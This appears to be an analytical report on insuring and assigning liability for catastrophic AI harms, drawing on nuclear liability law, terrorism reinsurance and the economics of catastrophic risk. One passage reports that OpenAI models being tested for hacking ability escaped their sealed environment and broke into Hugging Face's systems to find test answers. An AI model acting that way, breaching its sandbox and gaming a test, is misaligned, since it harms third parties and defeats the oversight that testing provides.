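Some supporters of the Act deny that it subsidizes the nuclear industry. Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"* quotes Rothwell's later conclusion that the industry has received no direct subsidy through the Act. That may be true in the narrow sense that the government has not had to pay for a large accident. But Heyes argues convincingly that if somebody else paid for your car insurance, you would be better off even in years when you didn't crash.

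### Unlimited liability in Japan

Japanese law puts no cap on a nuclear operator's liability. When an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, three reactors released radiation. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had the ¥120 billion (about $1.5 billion at the time) in financial security that the law required.

Damages to the public have since exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites, so the money arranged in advance covered less than 2 percent of them. Arceneaux and colleagues put the total at more than $200 billion in 2011 dollars, which seems to include cleanup costs.

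TEPCO couldn't pay the rest. The Japanese government created a fund to advance the money, took control of the company in 2012, and required TEPCO and other nuclear operators to repay the fund over many years. Shareholders lost a great deal, but the government kept the company operating so that it could continue paying. Electricity customers will pay much of the cost, and taxpayers pay the interest.

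Unlimited liability thus had less effect on who paid than the name suggests. TEPCO's debt to victims had no ceiling, whereas in the US, liability for an accident at three reactors would be capped at about $47.8 billion, roughly half of Fukushima's $90 billion, and Congress would decide what to do about the rest. But Japan ended up with something like the American second layer, in which the whole industry pays after an accident, and had to design it during the disaster.

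International treaties provide much less. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes three tiers under the Paris Convention, which covers mainly European countries: at least €700 million from private insurance, at least €500 million from the country concerned and at least €300 million from the member countries together. The total of €1.5 billion is about a tenth of the US amount, although countries may require more. The US belongs to a different treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which would add only about $57 million after an American accident.

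The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* overstates the capacity of the world's insurers when it argues that they could cover the whole cost of an accident because they collected about $4.3 trillion in non-life premiums in 2023. Most of that money goes to pay claims for car crashes, fires and everything else they insure.

### Whether a cap weakens care

Heyes argues that a profit-maximising company will work harder to prevent a catastrophe if it has more to lose from one. He acknowledges that there is little hard evidence of this in the nuclear industry. In a Canadian court case over a similar cap, the economist Ralph Winter cited a memo from the utility Ontario Hydro as evidence that the company had discretion over safety even under regulation and looked for alternatives to spending more on it.

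The government's guarantee did little to reward care either. Its fee was $30 a year per megawatt of heat output, so the owner of a 3,000-megawatt reactor paid $90,000 a year however well they ran it. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, concludes that the fee could have influenced only the choice of reactor size.

Defenders of the cap can reply that an owner has plenty to lose even with a cap. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what insurers paid for claims from the public. A cap above an owner's total assets also removes little incentive, since the owner couldn't pay more than it owns. The NRC and the industry's own inspectors can also force owners to take precautions they wouldn't otherwise take. Trout (2026) reports that critical safety incidents at US reactors have fallen by more than 90 percent, and gives insurers part of the credit.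 But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and there is no uncapped US nuclear industry for comparison.

How reactor owners split the cost of an accident probably affects their incentive to take care more than the size of the cap does. In a $15.5 billion accident, the owner of the failed reactor would pay $158 million, about 1 percent of the total and the same as the owner of any other reactor. If Congress raised the cap to $100 billion and kept equal shares, that owner would still pay about 1 percent. Charging more to the owner that had the accident, or to owners with poor inspection results, would do more to encourage care.

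### Trout's proposal for AI developers

Trout would apply the nuclear model to "critical AI occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid).

| Feature | Meaning | Trout's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | A cap on what the developer must pay | Insurance without a cap would be unaffordable |
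| Strict | Victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless | Developers are best placed to prevent these harms |
| Exclusive | Victims can't claim from anyone else, such as the deployer | Less litigation, and more insurance available for one party |

Developers would have to carry insurance. Trout suggests a cap well above what a developer could pay from its own assets, but thinks a cap far above $200 billion would reduce AI development without making it more careful. Trout separately proposes government cover for losses that nobody will insure.

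Compulsory insurance is the best part of this plan. A company with $20 billion of assets can ignore any loss above $20 billion, even if its liability is unlimited. If it must insure up to $200 billion and the premium reflects its precautions, it pays for a much larger share of the risk. Trout adds that the most successful developer may be the one that most underestimates the danger, and with compulsory insurance that company has to pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate.

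Under exclusive liability, deployers can't be sued, so they have less reason to supervise their agents. Trout accepts that deployers can reduce harm, but expects their role to shrink as agents become more autonomous.

The larger difficulty is finding $200 billion of insurance. After almost 70 years, the nuclear pool offers $500 million per site, and Trout and colleagues think insurers can provide billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 only if they cooperate. In a 2025 paper, Trout favours a specialised insurer that covers only catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual owned by the developers. Trout would bar "pure captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, but says the company did not fund this research.

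### Differences between reactors and AI

A developers' mutual would have very few members to share a loss. The table shows how much each member would owe if they split equally the funding of a pool the size of the nuclear industry's second layer, or one that reached Trout's $200 billion.

| Members | $15 billion pool | $200 billion pool |
|---|---|---|
| 95, as for US reactors | $158 million | $2.1 billion |
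| 10 | $1.5 billion | $20 billion |
| 5 | $3 billion | $40 billion |
| 3 | $5 billion | $67 billion |

The developer that caused the disaster might also be bankrupt, which in a group of five would raise the others' shares by a quarter.

A promise to pay later would also be less reliable from an AI developer than from a reactor owner. A reactor owner has a plant and a long stream of income from electricity. An AI developer's value lies largely in its models, and after a catastrophe a government might order it to switch them off, or investors might abandon the industry. Developers would therefore need to post much more of the money in advance. If each of five developers had a $3 billion stake, it would cost each of them $150 million a year at 5 percent.

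AI insurers also have less to learn from than nuclear insurers did. Reddy, writing about insurance and AI liability, notes that nuclear insurers could model reactors because designs were fairly stable, physics limited the ways they could fail, and past incidents helped calibrate the models. Trout (2026) replies that testers can attack a live AI system cheaply, which nobody can do with a nuclear plant. Such tests should help insurers model common faults, but they help less with catastrophes, because testers can't safely cause one and the next AI model may behave differently.

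*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) still considers nuclear energy the most direct parallel among the industries it examines. Critics object that nuclear weapons have central control and clear physical constraints that AI lacks, and the paper replies that it compares AI to civilian power stations. But civilian reactors have physical constraints too, since a reactor stays in one place and an accident does most of its damage nearby. Nuclear treaties also generally send claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. A faulty AI model could harm people in dozens of countries on the same day, and without a treaty, a cap in the developer's own country wouldn't bind courts elsewhere.

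A cap on each accident requires a rule for counting accidents. The Congressional Research Service's figure of $47.8 billion for a Fukushima-like disaster counts the second layer three times, once for each reactor. However, the Act treats a plant with six small 120-megawatt reactors as a single reactor when setting the owners' contributions, which cuts the plant's maximum payment from $995.6 million to $165.9 million. If one faulty update caused agents at 1,000 companies to fail, a law for AI would have to specify whether the developer faced one cap or 1,000.

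## Risks that insurers refuse and who carries them

Private insurers provide the first $500 million of cover for an accident at a US nuclear plant. By contrast, specialist AI policies were capped at $25 million to $50 million per customer by August 2026, and dozens of US insurers had applied to exclude AI from their ordinary business policies. Losses that insurers refuse to cover fall on the company responsible, then on its victims if it can't pay, and sometimes on taxpayers.

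### Berliner's criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists nine of them. The table applies them to three harms from AI.

| Criterion | An agent's faulty refund | A long outage at a major model provider | A catastrophic loss of control over AI |
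|---|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Yes | Yes, since customers don't choose when the provider fails | Doubtful, since the danger depends on what developers decide to build |
| The largest possible loss is bearable | Yes | No, unless every policy has a low limit | No |
| The average loss is predictable | Yes | Partly, from past cloud outages | No |
| Losses are frequent enough to measure | Yes | Partly, since long outages are rare | No, since none has happened |
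| The insurer knows about as much as the customer | Partly | Partly, since neither can see inside the provider | No, since developers know far more about their own models |
| A premium exists that both sides accept | Yes | Only for limited cover | Only for a small layer, if at all |
| Both sides can accept the policy limit | Yes | Partly | No |
| Cover is consistent with public policy | Yes | Yes | Disputed, since it could encourage recklessness |
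| The law permits cover | Yes | Yes | For accidents, but generally not for deliberate harm |

The refund's only weak point is that the deployer knows how closely it supervises its agent and the insurer doesn't. This can cause adverse selection, where the riskiest deployers are the most eager to buy cover, and moral hazard, where deployers take less care once they are covered. An insurer can limit both by testing the agent and making the deployer pay part of each claim.

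In an outage, each customer's claim may be modest, but thousands arrive together. Berliner's list covers this only indirectly, through the largest possible loss. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a shorter list that includes independence as a separate criterion. They judge that false statements by AI systems meet every criterion, but that dependence on a few model providers fails three: losses aren't independent, they have no clear upper limit, and no premium would suit both insurer and customer.

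An insurer that held enough capital to pay every customer's full limit at once would spend about 5 percent of those limits each year on the capital alone. Trout puts typical cyber premiums at 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit, which is too little to cover that cost. Insurers therefore cover outages only in part, and Trout and colleagues advise them to exclude failures of upstream AI models for now. Applying that exclusion requires the agent's logs, because without them nobody can tell whether the model or the deployer was at fault.

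Loss of control fails most of the criteria for insurability, but insurers can sometimes price a risk without past losses. Life insurers had modelled pandemics for years and came through COVID-19 fairly well, according to Trout. Business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against them. Anticipating a danger evidently helps, and it could let insurers price a small layer of loss-of-control damage, though it wouldn't provide the money to cover the rest.

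In 2025 the Geneva Association applied the nine criteria to generative AI as a whole and found that it failed three, partly failed five and met one. CSIS reports this result but is inconsistent about which three failed. It lists the largest possible loss and information each time, but gives the third as the average loss in one place and the frequency of losses in another.

CSIS also shows that the average loss is unpredictable by citing losses that range from 812 Canadian dollars, for an airline chatbot's false advice, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It attributes them all to AI systems that confidently produce false content, but the settlement was about how Anthropic obtained books to train its models. An insurer that priced each kind of harm separately would face a narrower range of losses for each.

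### Exclusions and limits in 2026

Standard wording that removes generative AI from US general liability policies took effect in January 2026. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year. CSIS cites a report in *The Information* that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because of an accusation alone. In July the company that drafts the standard wording confirmed it was working on exclusions for AI agents.

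Insurers that are allowed to exclude AI won't necessarily do so. AIG, for example, has permission but says it has no current plans to use it. Most older policies neither include nor exclude AI, which insurers call silent coverage. Trout and colleagues estimate that silent coverage made up over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026.

An incident in July showed how uncertain silent coverage can be. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a sealed environment when the models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. A review with input from about 700 security chiefs advised companies to check how their policies define a "user", because a policy that limits the term to employees and contractors might not cover what a rogue agent does. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI that settled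 who should pay.

The leading developers have more cover than their customers, but not much more. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay its copyright settlement from its own funds. Both have reportedly considered insuring themselves through captives, which would set aside their own money without adding any from outside.

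Developers also pass risk to their customers by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A deployer that pays $100,000 a year and suffers a $10 million loss could recover at most 1 percent of that loss from OpenAI. The main exception is intellectual property, where the large developers promise to cover claims against their customers.

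Insurers may well be able to cover AI harms such as refunds, bad advice and leaked data, but the evidence that they can cover catastrophes is much weaker. CSIS quotes the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who predicted in May 2026 that worries about insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and several insurers have started to sell explicit AI cover without government help. However, the sale of $50 million policies is little evidence that insurers can sell $5 billion ones.

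### Coding 55 threats against 26 products

Leung and colleagues made the most detailed map of this market. They compared 55 threats, such as deepfake fraud and biased decisions, with a total of 26 insurance products, older kinds of policy and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations and settled disagreements by discussion. Language models helped find and check sources.

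| Public position | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Cover stated | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| Not applicable, or too little evidence | 969 | – |

Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if an insurer's website named it, even though the contract might have narrower terms. They describe the 52.7 percent as an upper limit and note that none of the specialist AI products has published a record of its claims. The figure doesn't measure the share of AI claims that insurers would pay.

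The count also gives every combination equal weight, whatever the size of the policy or the harm. Dependence on a few model providers counts as only one of the 55 threats, and no product covers the losses it could cause across many insurers' customers. Cover also doesn't match need very closely. Seven products cover the gradual decline of a model's accuracy, which caused none of the 3,054 public incidents in a companion study, while only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

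Another map, which the Geneva Association adapted from work by the insurance broker Aon, seems to show far less coverage. It compares 14 AI risks with eight traditional kinds of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Much of the difference arises because this map leaves out specialist AI products. Many of its exclusions are also unremarkable, such as a policy for employment disputes not covering a patent claim.

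### Capacity compared with possible losses

| Scale | Money available | Losses of about that size |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of millions of dollars | Specialist AI policy: $25–50 million | Deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup: $25 million |
| Hundreds of millions | OpenAI's reported cover: up to $300 million | Delta's costs from the CrowdStrike outage: $500 million |
| Billions | Mostly a developer's own assets | Anthropic's copyright settlement: $1.5 billion |
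| Tens of billions | All catastrophe bonds, November 2026: $66 billion | The whole CrowdStrike outage in the US |
| Hundreds of billions | The capital of all the world's reinsurers | The attacks of 11 September 2001: about $150 billion |
| Trillions | Governments | A severe cyberattack scenario: $1.1 trillion in the US over five years. COVID-19: about $20 trillion in the US |

The larger sums in the middle column, catastrophe bonds and reinsurers' capital, already back hurricanes, earthquakes and many other risks, and their owners would commit only a small part to AI. The societal scale begins at a $50 billion loss, of which a $50 million policy would pay 0.1 percent and OpenAI's reported cover would pay 0.6 percent.

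Trout thinks major insurers might sell a developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6 to 10 percent of the limit a year. At that rate, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Trout expects nobody would sell cover much above $500 million.

### A mutual owned by developers

The mutual that Trout favours would belong to the developers it insures, who would pay premiums and get back any surplus. Trout wants a law requiring the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. If they didn't form a mutual, the government could make insurers provide the cover through a joint association, probably at a higher price.

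A small compulsory policy would give insurers far less reason than a $2 billion policy to study the danger before they sell the cover. If the law required $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms, Trout expects that insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could and learn what to charge from the claims that came in. The largest developers would use captives.

As in the nuclear industry, members would have a reason to monitor one another. They understand the technology better than an outside insurer, and could lend their engineers to the insurer they own. But members are also competitors, so they might resist sharing secrets, or they might agree on lenient rules. Trout sees a particular danger where victims must prove negligence. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can reduce claims by keeping safety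 standards low. This is another reason for the strict liability Trout proposes.

Funding is a harder problem. To pay one $2 billion claim without reinsurance, five equal members would need to contribute $400 million each. If a shared flaw led to claims of that size against two members at once, each contribution would rise to $800 million, and the $4 billion total would still be only 8 percent of the smallest societal-scale loss.

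### Shared residual liability

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer can't pay for all the harm it is responsible for, other developers pay the rest. The proposal is based on US state guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the claims of a failed competitor. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated by a formula from figures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

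Suppose a developer with $20 billion of assets causes $100 billion of damage. It pays $20 billion, and the other developers owe the remaining $80 billion. If there are four others, with risk shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, they owe $32 billion, $24 billion, $16 billion and $8 billion.

This gives developers a strong incentive to prevent one another's accidents. Reducing the yearly chance of this catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 would save the developer with the largest share $3.2 million a year on average. The same reduction in the chance of a $15 billion nuclear accident would save the owner of one reactor about $16,000. Friedman expects developers to respond by sharing safety tools and agreeing on audits, and suggests an antitrust exemption so they can do this legally.

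Each developer's incentive to make its own models safer is less certain. The suggested inputs measure a developer's size better than how careful it is, so a developer that doubled its spending on safety could owe the same share as before. Friedman offers these inputs only as examples, and a better formula could include inspection results.

A developer may also take more risk because others will share the cost. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the developer spend everything it has before the others pay anything, so that it has no less to lose than under ordinary liability. But Friedman accepts that this could destroy a company that is well placed to reduce future risks across the industry, perhaps because it is close to a safety breakthrough. Alternatively, the others could start paying before the developer has spent everything, with their payments treated as loans.

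The nuclear industry's shared premiums are capped, but the proposal sets no ceiling on what the other developers owe, so a large enough catastrophe could bankrupt one after another. AI companies would probably lose much of their value in such a disaster, so the $80 billion might not exist when the victims needed it. Developers could set money aside through a mutual, as Friedman encourages, but then their savings would matter more than what they legally owed.

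### Three tiers and a federal backstop

A backstop is a commitment to pay losses above what private parties cover. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes one as the last of three tiers:

1. Leading developers must buy private liability insurance.
2. A pool that the industry runs pays for recurring losses short of a catastrophe.
3. The federal government reinsures the rare, extreme losses.

Developers would have to meet safety conditions to take part, and regulators could change the conditions as the technology changed. This would give the government some influence without requiring a licence for every new model. The second tier is the weak point because it pools recurring, moderate losses, which insurers handle best, so it adds little where private money is scarcest. Taxpayers would probably start paying at a lower level of loss than if the industry's pool covered catastrophes.

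CSIS would have private insurance pay first, then a shared industry fund, then the government, as in the nuclear system. It mentions about $500 million for the insurance layer and the low tens of billions for the fund. Before any federal layer was created, a national database would collect AI incidents, and regulators would identify which losses insurers refuse to cover. Congress could then decide whether a federal backstop was necessary and where it should start.

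The law would also have to specify what kind of failure it covers, how large a loss triggers payment and which official decides. CSIS cites the drug company Merck, which spent years in court over whether a war exclusion applied to its $1.4 billion claim for the NotPetya cyberattack. Merck settled with its insurers in 2024. A vague definition of an AI catastrophe could delay payments for just as long.

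Waiting for data makes sense for ordinary failures, but less so for a catastrophe that may happen only once, because a database of small incidents might never show how likely it is. CSIS also argues that a backstop that never paid out would cost nothing. The government would spend no cash, but its promise would still have value to developers, like the cap on nuclear liability. Unless the government charges a fee that rises with the risk, developers get this protection for free and may take less care as a result. Leung and colleagues rate a government backstop as having the highest moral hazard of the six arrangements they compare.

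### What the terrorism program shows

The US has run a backstop of this kind for terrorism since 2002. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover from many policies. Airlines and builders needed insurance to satisfy their lenders, so the withdrawal grounded aircraft and stopped major construction projects. Trout and colleagues estimate that deaths and property damage account for only $56 billion of the roughly $150 billion total loss. Most of the rest came from fear, and the sudden lack of insurance made the damage worse.

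Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, an insurer first pays losses equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines of business. The government then pays 80 percent of the remainder, within a yearly limit of $100 billion for the whole program. For example, an insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $1.2 billion of terrorism losses would pay $400 million, and the government would pay $800 million. The government charges nothing in advance, though it can recover money later through surcharges on policyholders.

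The program brought insurers back, partly because the Act obliges them to offer terrorism cover. But Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite a 2011 study by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky as evidence of moral hazard. Once an insurer passes its deductible, each extra dollar of loss costs it only 20 cents, so it has less reason to avoid concentrating its customers in one city or to demand better security from them.

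A similar program for AI could reduce care more than the terrorism program does, because an AI developer decides how powerful a model to build and when to release it, while an insurer or a building's owner has little influence over whether terrorists attack. The terrorism program is therefore better evidence that a government backstop can keep insurance available than that it can avoid encouraging risk. Having the AI industry pay part of a loss before the government pays would help, provided the developer that caused the loss paid more than the others.

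### Whether insurers would make AI safer

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in 2025 that cyber insurance shows why insurers are unlikely to act as private regulators. Supporters of compulsory insurance often hope that insurers will do this by charging careless developers more or refusing to cover them. According to CSIS's summary of the study, cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding good security. They set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped to finance further attacks.

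Trout also notes from the same study that insurers can reduce what they pay by reducing either harm or their customers' legal liability. Some hired lawyers who helped bury damaging information after a breach, which protected the customer in court but made it harder to learn from the failure. Schwarcz and Wolff also doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI developer from a careless one well enough to charge them different prices.

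Trout replies that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh the care that customers stop taking once they have cover, and that this is more likely with a few large customers, large policies, catastrophic risks and clear liability. Studies of pollution insurance give this some support. Cover for frequent, small releases sometimes led to more pollution, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm.

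Trout also argues that insurers can have an effect without precise prices. They can refuse cover unless a customer takes specific precautions, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor login, or charge according to the scale and type of business. Charging this way would make widespread use of AI more expensive and could discourage hasty releases, but it wouldn't reward a developer for making each release safer.

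Trout's evidence that cyber insurers price their overall risk well is less relevant. In 2017, the year of NotPetya, US cyber insurers paid out only about 32 percent of their premiums in claims. They made money, partly by excluding catastrophes, which is compatible with Schwarcz and Wolff's account of insurers' failure to improve security.

The two sides disagree less than they seem. Schwarcz and Wolff describe what happens when many insurers compete to sell limited policies, which is close to the AI market of 2026. Trout mostly accepts that such a market would do little for safety, and relies on a law that would create a different kind of market. Until such a law exists, Schwarcz and Wolff are the better guide to what insurers will do. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, is a partial exception. It covers only customers that pass an audit, and has outside testers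 check their systems every quarter. Comparing its customers' incident rates with those of similar uninsured companies would be a useful test, if the comparison accounted for safer companies being more likely to pass the audit.

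## Putting a money value on civilization-scale harm

Insurers can't price a catastrophic loss of control over AI partly because nobody can say how large the average loss would be. One way to estimate the harm is to multiply the value governments place on preventing one death by the world's population, which gives a total far beyond all the wealth in existence. But a very small chance of that disaster has an expected cost that a large company or a government could conceivably pay.

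### The value of a statistical life

When a government agency considers a safety rule, it often compares the cost of the rule with the deaths it would prevent. To do this, it uses the value of a statistical life (VSL), which comes from the choices people make about small risks. Suppose workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year in return for $1,000 more pay. Ten thousand such workers receive $10 million between them, and on average one of them dies:

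VSL = $1,000 / 0.0001 = $10 million

What people pay for safer products gives similar evidence. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) mentions job choices and consumer purchases as decisions in which safety matters.

US agencies don't all treat the value of a statistical life the same way. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, last updated in March 2026) sets it at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and real incomes have risen. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance in 2024 that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate, then withdrew it in February 2026. Fortune's commentary *The EPA just valued a human life at $0* reports that the Environmental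 Protection Agency used to count about $11.7 million per life but has stopped counting lives saved when it evaluates air pollution rules.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in risk, so it becomes misleading when the risk is large. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, points out that at $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than average US output per person of about $85,000. At that rate, avoiding certain death would be worth $10 million, which few people have.

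*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) gives a formula that can show how the rate changes. Under a common assumption about risk aversion, a person who spends $100,000 a year, has a VSL of $10 million, and can pay only out of this year's spending would give up a share 100q/(1 + 100q) of that spending to avoid a chance q of death. The same assumptions also determine the payment the person would need to accept the risk.

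| Chance of death | VSL × chance | Most the person would pay to avoid it | Least the person would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $990 | $1,010 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,100 | $11,100 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $50,000 | No sum is enough |
| 1 in 10 | $1 million | $91,000 | No sum is enough |
| Certain | $10 million | $99,000 | No sum is enough |

The three amounts are nearly equal for small risks, which is why the VSL works well for seat belts, but they differ widely for large risks. The last column is arguably the relevant one for AI, because the developer imposes the risk on other people.

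### The extinction arithmetic

With those warnings, the multiplication is easy. If a disaster killed all 8.2 billion people alive, the harm at $10 million each would be

8.2 billion × $10 million = $82 quadrillion

The harm is about 160 times the world's total private wealth, which is very roughly $500 trillion, so nobody could post enough collateral to cover it.

The total also depends on whose VSL it uses. At $14.2 million per life, it is $116 quadrillion. But both figures reflect American incomes. Weitzman puts the VSL at very roughly 100 times a person's yearly consumption, so if consumption averages about $10,000 worldwide, the VSL is $1 million and the total is $8.2 quadrillion. Scaling the VSL to consumption values a poor person's life less than a rich person's, which many people would reject, but it more accurately describes what people could pay to protect themselves.

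Multiplying the total by the probability of the disaster gives its expected cost. A one-in-a-million chance of an $82 quadrillion harm has an expected cost of $82 billion. Someone might be able to pay this expected cost, but it is more than the $66 billion in all catastrophe bonds outstanding. It is also a large fraction of the hundreds of billions of dollars in economic value that Trout and colleagues say analysts expect AI agents to produce in 2030. If the one-in-a-million chance recurs every year, the expected cost is $82 billion a year.

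Doubts about probability matter even more than doubts about the VSL. Jones cites a 2024 survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. A 5 percent chance has an expected cost of $4.1 quadrillion, which is again more than the world's total wealth, so the charge is affordable only if the risk is tiny.

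The cost of a disaster short of extinction includes survivors' economic losses as well as deaths. At $10 million per life, a million deaths would cost $10 trillion before counting those losses. Trout and colleagues warn that even $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of output if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

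The extinction arithmetic takes the probability as known. Weitzman asked what happens when people have to estimate the chance of a disaster from limited experience. The result, which Weitzman called the "dismal theorem", concerns how much a society would give up today to have one more unit of consumption in the future for certain. That unit is worth a great deal if the future might be desperately poor. Writing C for future consumption relative to today's, β for the discount on the future and η for risk aversion, the amount is

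E[M] = β × E[C^(−η)]

With η = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to a society whose consumption has halved. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

1. People are risk-averse at every level of consumption, so an extra dollar keeps gaining value as they get poorer.
2. Nobody knows how widely future outcomes could vary, and people have to estimate this from a finite number of observations.
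3. Nobody knows of a firm limit on how bad the harm could be.

The second assumption makes the tail heavy. Even if outcomes follow a normal distribution, which has a thin tail, a person who doesn't know its spread has to average over many possible spreads, including very wide ones. The average is a Student-t distribution, whose tails follow a power law. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on an infinite-mean model of losses.

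For severe enough disasters, the value of an extra dollar then grows faster than the probability shrinks. Suppose we measure a fall in consumption in steps, each dividing consumption by 2.7. With η = 2, each step makes an extra dollar 7.4 times as valuable. If the probability density follows a power law with an exponent of 10, it drops about 1,000-fold from step 1 to step 2, but only 2.6-fold from step 10 to step 11 and 1.1-fold from step 100 to step 101. Worse disasters therefore eventually add more and more to the expected value of an extra dollar, which is infinite.

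To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a floor below which consumption can't fall. He derives it from something like the value of a statistical life, applied to civilization as a whole. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1 percent, and an extra dollar at the floor is worth 100 times as much as in the first case. Weitzman proves that E[M] rises without limit as the value of civilization rises, for any finite number of observations.

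For any fixed floor, E[M] approaches its true value as observations accumulate. But no one has observed a civilization-scale AI disaster, so an estimate for AI would depend almost entirely on the floor the analyst chose.

### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepts the mathematics but argues that the assumptions are too extreme. If avoiding zero consumption has infinite value, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even when its chance of hitting Earth is one in 10 followed by a million zeros. But real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when preventing them costs too much.

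Nordhaus also shows that a heavy tail doesn't by itself make the expected value of an extra dollar infinite. In a simplified model where severe falls in consumption follow a power law with exponent k, it is infinite only if risk aversion is at least k + 1. Nordhaus estimated k from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got values from about 3.7 to 4.5 for falls of more than 15 percent. With k = 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which Nordhaus considers higher than people normally show.

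This evidence is weaker than it seems. For the worst falls, above 70 percent, Nordhaus estimates k at 2.36, so risk aversion of about 3.4 would be enough. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) gives the usual range in economics as 2 to 5, which includes 3.4. The data also come from countries that had neighbours to trade with and receive aid from, and necessarily exclude any disaster that nobody survived.

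Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about the climate figures. Weitzman assumed a 5 percent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, based partly on an average of the upper estimates from 22 studies. Nordhaus objected that averaging the extremes of separate studies exaggerates the uncertainty, and he used ice-core records to argue for an upper limit of about 12°C. No comparable physical record could establish an upper limit on the damage from AI.

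Weitzman (2009) had already answered an earlier version of these objections in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount, and that analysts can easily remove the infinity by capping the harm or thinning the tail. But the finite answer then depends on how they remove it. Nordhaus's own climate model uses the kind of utility function that produces the asteroid result, which Weitzman took as further evidence that cost-benefit results are fragile.

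Nordhaus is right that the theorem doesn't prove that society should spend everything on preventing a catastrophe. Weitzman is right about the remaining problem, which matters more for collateral. A regulator who calculates a stake from an assumed worst case largely determines the answer by choosing that assumption. Nordhaus also concludes that analysts should stay alert to other extreme events, including "robotic enslavement."

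### Several catastrophes at once

AI is one of several possible sources of catastrophe, and Martin and Pindyck show that the values of preventing each one can't be added up. In their simplest example, two disasters will each halve consumption at a future date unless society prevents them. Prevention costs a fraction of consumption both today and at that date. With risk aversion of 2 and no discounting, society would give up the following shares of consumption.

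| What society prevents | Most it would pay |
|---|---|
| One disaster, when no other threatens | 33% of consumption |
| One disaster, when the other will still happen | 40% |
| Both disasters | 60% |

The threat of a second disaster makes preventing the first more valuable, because losses hurt more when people are already poor. But preventing both is worth 60 percent, not 80, because paying to prevent one leaves less to spend and makes paying to prevent the other more painful.

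Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can therefore lead society to prevent too many disasters. If preventing each of the two disasters is worth 40 percent of consumption and costs 35 percent, both projects pass the usual test. But society does best by preventing only one, because after it has paid for that, preventing the other is worth only 33 percent of remaining consumption, less than the 35 percent it costs. The same can happen with many small disasters. If preventing each is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent, society should stop after 17 when risk aversion is 2, and after 6 when it is 4.

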